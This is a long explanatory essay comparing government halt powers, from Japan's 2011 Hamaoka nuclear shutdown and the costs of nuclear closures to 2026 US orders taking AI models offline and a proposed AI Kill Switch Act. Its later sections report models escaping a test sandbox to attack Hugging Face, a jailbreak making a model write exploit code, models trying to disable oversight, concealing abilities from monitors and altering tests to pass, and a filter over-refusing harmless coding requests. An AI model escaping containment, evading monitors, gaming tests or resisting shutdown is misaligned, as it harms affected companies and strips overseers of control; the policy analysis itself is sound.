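The Hamaoka plant stands on the coast southwest of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked its owner, Chubu Electric Power, to stop all its reactors until the company had built a seawall and taken other precautions. Units 4 and 5 were running, and unit 3 was shut down for inspection.

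Kan cited an official estimate of an 87% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would strike the region within 30 years. If the risk were constant, the chance would be about 6.6% a year, or nearly 13% over two years of building work. These figures are for an earthquake, not an accident. Chubu had long maintained that Hamaoka could withstand such an earthquake, and a reporter pointed out that the government had accepted that claim until then.

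When another reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan replied, "I have simply made a request," according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. He said the law gave him no way to order the shutdown, and that he would keep trying to persuade Chubu if it refused.

Chubu's directors met on Saturday without reaching a decision, then agreed on Monday 9 May to shut down Hamaoka. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down*, the company still said the plant had adequate protection against tsunamis. Shanghai Daily's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* had called the request "a virtual order". Japanese officials often use such requests, known as administrative guidance, and the law forbids them to punish a company for declining. But Kan had sent his request through the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also decided whether Chubu could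 raise its electricity prices. Eight weeks after Fukushima, a refusal would also have been very unpopular.

The FDA asks drug companies to stop sales in much the same way, though it usually has some legal power it can use if they refuse. Kan had no such power, but the utility agreed to his request in three days.

### How the other reactors stayed shut

At the time of the accident, 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were running. One cabinet minister worried that the Hamaoka request would lead other reactors to close "in a domino effect", according to *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. The other reactors did close, but mostly for scheduled maintenance.

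Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and before 2011 they routinely restarted afterwards. In July 2011 the government said that reactors would have to pass "stress tests", computer studies of how they would cope with extreme earthquakes and tsunamis, before restarting. Utilities also had agreements with local authorities and by custom did not restart a reactor without the governor's consent, although no statute gave governors a veto. Few governors agreed. Reactors stayed shut after their inspections, and the last one still running, in Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again between July 2012 and September 2013.

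Japan's halt was harder to challenge than Germany's because a Japanese utility whose governor said nothing had no order to contest, whereas RWE had a written order it could take to court. The Japanese halt also had no end date.

Japan then replaced this improvised arrangement with a formal one. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, a new regulator independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, opened in September 2012. Its safety standards took effect in July 2013. They required owners to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis at each site, install more backup power and cooling, and prepare for a meltdown. A change in the law made new standards binding on existing reactors as well, so each idle reactor now had to meet them before it could restart:

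1. The regulator approves the changes to the reactor's basic design.
2. It approves the detailed construction plans.
3. It approves the rules for running the plant safely.
4. Inspectors check the finished work.

Utilities also continued to seek local consent. In August 2015, Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new standards, and by the end of 2022 ten had restarted. Hamaoka was not among them, even though Chubu had built a 22-metre seawall. Kan had asked for a seawall and similar measures, but the company now had to satisfy a different authority on many other points.

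The standards can also stop a reactor that has already restarted. In March 2020, Sendai 1 shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building a backup control facility for use in a terrorist attack. The owner had known about the deadline for years, so this halt was much fairer than the one at Biblis.

### More coal in Germany

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha made the best-known estimate of the German phase-out's cost in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

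To estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, the three economists trained a machine learning program on data from 2010 to 2019. It predicted each power plant's output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices, renewable output and limits on the grid. They used it to predict hourly output with and without the closures, then calculated the extra fuel burned at each plant and estimated the extra pollution and deaths. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says the result held after they allowed for faster investment in renewables.

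An earlier version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues (2020), used data up to 2017 and estimated a higher cost of $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from air pollution deaths. The Washington Examiner based its headline, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, on that version. The large drop between versions shows how sensitive the total is to the method.

The working paper shows German coal plants' output staying roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while renewables grew quickly and Germany's net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. According to the study, coal output would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. That is plausible, since reactors are cheaper to run than coal plants, but nobody can observe it directly. The estimate also covers years of permanent closures, so it doesn't measure what the three-month moratorium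 cost.

### Higher bills in Japan

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) looked for harm from higher electricity prices in Japan. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, home to 28% of the country's population.

Japan had ten electricity regions with one supplier each, and some had relied on nuclear power far more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, residential prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, which had both used a lot of nuclear power, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had used none. Suppliers needed government permission to raise prices, so increases came in sudden steps at different times in different regions. This let economists separate the effect of price from other changes after the earthquake, such as campaigns to save energy.

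Households used less electricity within a month or two of a price increase, especially in winter, because most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating. The economists compared deaths in very cold months at different price levels and found that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate is more than 4,500 deaths.

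The design is good, but some of the data are indirect. The economists lacked figures for electricity use in each city and inferred it from a survey of household spending. The survey data left out people living alone, who may be more at risk in the cold. World oil prices also affected bills, particularly in regions that had switched to burning oil.

The paper says the price increases caused more deaths than the accident, for which it cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. That projection leaves out deaths caused by the evacuation, which a brief on an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, put at 1,232. Including them brings the total to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities but well below the national figure. So the comparison depends on whether smaller towns and rural areas responded like the 21 cities.

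Comparing the two counts is also the wrong way to judge the halt. The benefit of closing reactors in 2012, after the accident, was a lower chance of another one, and neither count measures that.

### How much an avoided accident is worth

Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify Germany's phase-out. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion, or about €150 billion. By a rough calculation, the closures would have to remove a 2% annual chance of an accident that size to be worth €3 billion a year, and about a 5% chance to be worth €8 billion.

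Germany had closed ten reactors by 2017. For ten reactors, those percentages imply one such accident per 190 to 500 years of reactor operation. By 2011, the world's reactors had together run for roughly 14,000 years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 7,000 years of operation. For those percentages to be right, the closed reactors would have had to be at least 14 times as dangerous as the historical average.

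One reply is that an accident in Germany could do far more damage than Fukushima did, because Germany is densely populated and much of Fukushima's fallout blew out to sea. If a German accident cost ten times as much, the shutdowns would break even, on the lower estimate of €3 billion, at one accident in 5,000 years of operation. That is close to the historical rate, which is based on only two accidents. Engineers usually calculate much lower probabilities, but Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that reactor safety assessments of this kind are fundamentally implausible. If they are right, officials have no reliable figure for the benefit of the shutdowns.

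The harm from closing reactors depends on what replaces them. Most of the harm in Germany came from burning coal, so the same closures would have done far less damage if wind, solar or gas had filled the gap. In Japan, people died because higher electricity bills led households to use less heating, and help with winter heating might have prevented some of those deaths. Energy policy was therefore partly responsible for the harm. But a government that stops reactors within days has to use the power plants it already has, which in 2011 meant mainly fossil fuels in both countries.

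The estimates are therefore strong evidence against closing reactors in a hurry and running coal plants instead. They are weaker evidence against a short halt to check a specific danger, or against closing a particularly risky plant, as Hamaoka may have been.

### When others depend on what stops

The people harmed by the closures had no part in the decisions. RWE could argue in court about its lost income, but nobody there represented people living downwind of a coal plant, who could not have known which deaths were due to the closures. Deschenes suggests this as one reason why 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. By contrast, patients who would lose phenformin could speak at a public hearing before Califano suspended the drug.

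The cost of a shutdown also depends on how many plants stop at once. When one reactor closes, other plants can usually make up the lost power. Kan thought Japan could get through the summer without Hamaoka if people saved electricity, even though Chubu supplied a region with Toyota, Honda and Suzuki factories. With almost the whole fleet closed, replacement fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of Japan's economy, according to a government estimate that Neidell and colleagues cite. No official had to decide whether stopping all the reactors was worth that much, because the reactors stopped one at a time.

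Some of the costs appeared slowly. Japanese electricity suppliers had to cut their own spending before the ministry would let them charge more, so prices rose gradually over four years. Officials who looked at household bills in the first few months would have seen little sign of harm.

A plant may also provide services that its output figures don't show. Biblis A helped keep the voltage steady on the regional grid. The Hessischer Landtag's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis* describes how engineers converted the plant's generator after the reactor closed so that it could keep doing this without producing power. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany let its last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past the closing date that parliament had set in 2011.

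## 2023 to June 2026: existing federal powers over AI and the first order to take a model offline

In June 2026 no US statute dealt with switching off an AI model, whereas German states that closed reactors in 2011 could cite a law about reactors. US officials who wanted to stop a model had to use a power that Congress had written for something else. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* had already surveyed such powers and concluded that they could not together provide a full licensing system for advanced AI, though some might provide part of one.

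### Powers written for other purposes

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Menon praises for its clear drafting, is mainly a tool for getting companies to make things. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act's information-gathering section to require developers of the most capable AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

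The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, in theory, he could deny scarce chips to developers that don't meet safety conditions, or order them to put other work first. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and such an order would mostly slow development of the next model.

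The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 replaced the peacetime power Roosevelt had used to close the banks. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power could cut off a company's foreign customers, but it does not cover an American company serving Americans. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied largely on that exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning the video app TikTok.

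In February 2026 the Supreme Court again read IEEPA narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, but a president who used IEEPA to shut down an AI service should expect judges to read the statute's wording closely.

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president control devices that emit radio waves and close radio stations in a national emergency. In a war or under threat of war, he can also close wired communications. A data centre is not a radio station and may not count as a communications facility either. Closing the networks that connect it to customers would cut off much more than one AI model.

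The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has already removed AI systems from use. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. But the FTC needs a court injunction or its own case against the company before it can stop anything, so it has no emergency halt power in the ordinary sense.

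### California's attempt to require an off switch

All of these powers depend on the developer being able to switch its model off. In 2024 California's legislature tried to guarantee this with Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown had to cover the training run, the model and any modified versions that the developer still controlled, but not copies held by others.

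Under the bill, the attorney general would have had to go to court to seek a shutdown, since no state agency could order one on its own authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A federal agency can also stop using a supplier's product and make its contractors do the same. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, but Anthropic refused.

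On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". The company learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation barred the military from using Claude and contractors from using it on military work. It did not stop anyone else from using Claude, though Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

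At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had not used less intrusive measures because it had to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying from the company. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the six-month removal period, during which the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. But replacing software takes time, and Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients off a drug he considered an imminent hazard.

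Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's action on 26 March in a 43-page ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August a judge there found one designation unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) records.
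- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to put the other designation on hold. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The 180 days had run out about three weeks before that second ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

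### Nineteen days in June

While that case was going on, another department used export control to order a model offline, which the Pentagon's designation could not do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which run on computers their provider controls, so the provider can cut off access. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic built strong safeguards into Fable to keep the public from using those abilities, and offered Mythos, with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

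- **Tuesday 9 June.** Anthropic released both models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.
- **Friday 12 June.** At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Public access ended within ninety minutes, according to El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*.
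- **Sunday 14 June.** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.
- **Monday 15 June.** Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the national cyber director joined them.
- **Thursday 18 June.** Four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions.
- **Tuesday 23 June.** An Anthropic customer sued.
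- **Friday 26 June.** Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. They came to more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees for Mythos, but did not mention Fable.
- **Tuesday 30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

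Lutnick's order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so the company switched the models off for everyone. The ban also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

This makes the order an odd fit for the danger that prompted it. Export controls govern who receives a technology, not whether it is safe, and if Fable's safeguards had a serious flaw, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have left a supposedly dangerous model running throughout the United States. The model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic lacked the technical means to do so.

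### The two accounts

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable and written a report that reached the government.

The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or take the model down. He said that Anthropic refused and that the letter was a reluctant last resort. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

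If Sacks is right, the order followed a refused request, much as the suspension of Ixchiq did. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it received such a request. The House members asked Lutnick whether it had, and how much time the company had to respond.

According to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

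That claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and finding the same flaws does not prove that the jailbreak could not have produced anything worse. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department praised safeguards that another had treated as inadequate.

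The Washington Examiner gave a third explanation, attributing the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Neither Sacks nor Anthropic gave that reason. It would help explain why the order covered Mythos, since a hole in Fable's safeguards has little bearing on a model that is meant to have fewer safeguards.

Some observers suspected revenge for the quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. The quick settlement is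 some evidence against revenge, as is the government's request two weeks later that OpenAI hold back one of its models.

The evidence that could settle these questions is not public. The Commerce Department did not release Lutnick's letter, which became known because reporters obtained copies. The department also does not appear to have published the Amazon report, any technical evaluation of its own, the list of trusted partners or a reply to the House members.

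### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or activity. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect immediately and are not made public. Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

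Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department controls exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress clearly expected letters of this kind. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

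But the section applies to technologies that several agencies have jointly identified after a public comment period. The department could hardly have completed that process for models that were three days old. It might point out that it asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but it never finished the process for AI models in general. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

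The other provision, a regulation at 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets the department require a licence for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with military intelligence services in listed countries, which include China and Russia. Mythos's abilities make that fear reasonable, and Mayer Brown accepts that it has a factual basis. But the regulation covers particular countries and users. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including a British hospital or a Canadian employee of Anthropic, which nobody had done before.

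### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports. When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model stays on a server and the customer receives only text. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the government thinks it is controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

The controlled item could be the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Weights fit export law best, and a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, would have controlled some of them. But Fable's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers.

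The export could be the model's answers. Export law covers "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might count as an export. That would justify restricting such answers, but most people use the model for other things. To justify cutting off all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, a factual question on which the two sides disagree.

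The export could also be access itself, which is how Lutnick's letter seems to treat it. The government's case is weakest on this reading. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the software or its source code. Industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

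A bill that one chamber has passed is not strong evidence of what an older law means, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt. The department's own opinions are stronger evidence, because an agency can change its position but normally has to say so and give reasons. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, nevertheless thought the legal framework for the June order was "at least facially plausible", and much more plausible than the supply-chain designation.

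### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

A court might have decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a US software company with employees in Canada, had built its product around Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

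The order was lifted one week later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped its suit, and no judge ruled on its claims. Legion could have argued, as Samuel Sloan did against the SEC, that the agency might well repeat its action, particularly as Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a small company whose product is working again has little reason to pay for a test case, and Anthropic, which had far more at stake, chose to negotiate.

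### The seven questions

The order compares with the older halt powers as follows.

1. *Who decides?* Lutnick signed the letter himself. Drug law also puts an emergency suspension in the hands of a cabinet secretary, but by statute. The export regulation lets Commerce officials send such letters, so the next one may come from someone less senior.

2. *On what trigger?* An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. This is a prediction, about as loose as the SEC's "in its opinion", and it has no direct connection with the safety of the product.

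3. *With what evidence?* The regulation sets no standard of proof. On the day of the order, by Anthropic's account, officials had offered the company only verbal evidence. The NRC has to state its reasons in the order itself and, if challenged, show "adequate evidence". When the FDA suspended Ixchiq, it produced a memo that outsiders could pick apart case by case.

4. *How narrow can the order be?* It could have been much narrower. The department could have named particular countries, or left out Mythos, or set a deadline for blocking the reported technique. On 26 June it showed that it could approve users one group at a time, and the more powerful of the two models came back first because its users were easier to vet.

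5. *How long does it last?* "Until further notice." A limit of ten business days, like the SEC's, would have ended the order only a day or so before Lutnick did, but Anthropic would have known that from the start, and the department would have had to negotiate against the clock.

6. *Who reviews it, and when?* Almost nobody. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rule that a licence holder gets another chance and the usual right to judicial review. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2022, in a case about a Chinese textile company, that this leaves challengers with constitutional claims and the argument that officials plainly exceeded their powers. The letter offered Anthropic no later hearing. It could only apply for a licence through the department's website.

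7. *What allows a restart?* The letter of 12 June set no restart conditions, and the House members asked what they were and who would decide. The answer came only when the halt ended. In the letter lifting it, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

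Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which of these changes had persuaded officials. The NRC, by contrast, gave the owner of Crystal River a list of five repairs on the day it made that shutdown compulsory. The filter was a similar technical fix, but most of Anthropic's promises concerned its future relations with the government. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or "should circumstances change".

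### The voluntary process and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, the government was planning to rely on cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for developers to show those models to the government before release. According to Sobhan, the government would have a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners got it. The order also called for a clearinghouse, within 30 days, where government and industry would share information about software flaws and fix them.

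The framework is presumably voluntary because an executive order cannot give the government powers over companies that Congress has not granted. Fable had been through an informal version of it. If the government did test and approve the model before 9 June, the approval did not protect Anthropic for more than three days.

On 26 June OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

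The government asked OpenAI for a halt, or at least a delay, and OpenAI had seen what an order looked like two weeks earlier. Japan's prime minister could persuade the owner of the Hamaoka nuclear plant to close it without any legal power to require closure. The US government had a power of doubtful legality that no court had tested, and it may have been as effective in getting OpenAI to comply as a clearly lawful one. A request also leaves even less to review than an is-informed letter. OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge, and the public could not see what the government had asked for or why.

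The government has not been much more open about the permanent arrangements. The clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, launched on 14 July with a two-page press release. On 3 August the White House told reporters that the framework for reviewing models was complete. It would not disclose the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies had joined, though it reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. El-Mallawany's organisation, Protect Democracy, asked four agencies for the documents and had received none by 1 September, when it filed her declaration in court.

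### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic objected to this order but supported giving the government a halt power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, calling for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of any frontier model that an outside assessment shows to pose unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, and said that Lutnick's order did not meet that description.

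Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it. The suspicion has some basis, since large developers can afford outside assessments more easily than small ones. But the company kept to its position on the day the government switched off its newest product, when it could easily have argued that officials should have no such power.

An outside assessment would have helped in June. The dispute was largely about whether one technique let Fable do anything that weaker models could not already do, and independent testers with access to the Amazon report could probably have answered that within days. The proposal is less clear about what happens during testing. Amodei was writing about whether a developer may deploy a model, a decision that can usually wait for an assessor's report. Fable was already in use when the government received the Amazon report, and somebody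 had to decide whether it should keep running while the testers worked.

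## July to December 2026: the AI Kill Switch Act and rival designs

On 21 July 2026, less than three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Two days later, two members of the House introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the shutdown of AI systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

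Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions without a person directing each one, had attacked its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent had run on two of its models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) called them two of the company's most advanced. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that OpenAI had not yet released the other.

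OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. The test was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but the models got out and attacked a real company. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was adding stronger protections around its training and tests.

Export controls like those used in June would have been little help, because OpenAI was running the models itself and had no foreign customer to cut off.

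Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. They said their bill addressed the problems behind both incidents.

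### Which companies the bill covers

The text before the U.S. House sets two financial tests. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at U.S. cloud prices. The company must also offer the system, or a product built on it, to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

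The revenue test is ambiguous because the $500 million must come from "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, the bill would not reach the developer of a model released in June 2026 until 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. Developers replace their models so often that the bill might miss some models entirely. If the phrase means all of a company's large AI systems taken together, this gap does not arise.

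DHS could settle the question itself, since the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. Regular updates would let the law keep up with falling computing costs, but they would also give the department a lot of control over whom it may shut down.

### What a company must be able to do

The same 90-day deadline applies to rules on shutdown capability, which DHS would write through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Each company would have to maintain the ability to:

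1. stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
2. cut off users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky
4. shut the system down.

DHS must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, but the final rules might not include any of these.

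The third ability should make narrow orders practical, but it would not have helped Anthropic limit the June order to foreign users, because the bill does not require companies to know their users' nationality.

H.R. 9917 doesn't require anyone to test the off switch, and an untested switch may be as useless as Knight Capital's unconnected trading limit. The bill also doesn't count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed during an emergency would therefore owe no penalty for the failure if it fixed the switch in that time. DHS could require regular drills by rule. It must also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but those are due three months after the binding rules.

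### What counts as a covered incident

DHS can give an order only after it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
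- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because developers would have less reason to test for dangerous behaviour if a bad result could get their product shut down. But it also rules out some of the best early evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, who supports the bill, pointed out that advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests, but those tests could not have triggered an order.

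Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so DHS would not always have to wait for a disaster. The fourth kind is so broad that it arguably covers an agent that alters a software test to make a faulty program pass, since nobody intended that goal, though few people would call it an emergency. The main protection against overreach is a requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

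The list is much weaker on misuse by people. A model that helps a criminal may be doing just what its user asked, without concealing anything or resisting control. DHS would then probably have to wait until the damage reached the threshold.

Companies must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is a long time, because the report may be how DHS learns that it has grounds for an emergency order.

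### After the order

The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it has been running), notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify that compliance.

Preserving the weights avoids the problem in the 1908 poultry case, where destroying the product would also have destroyed the evidence. A developer that keeps its weights can let outside experts examine the model and put it back online if the order was mistaken.

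The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. DHS then has five days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the request fails. The company therefore gets an answer within about a week, but from the department that gave the order. The bill doesn't provide for a hearing or require DHS to show the company its evidence.

The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. It does not prohibit a stay, so the company could presumably ask for one. This is considerably more review than Anthropic could expect under export law in June.

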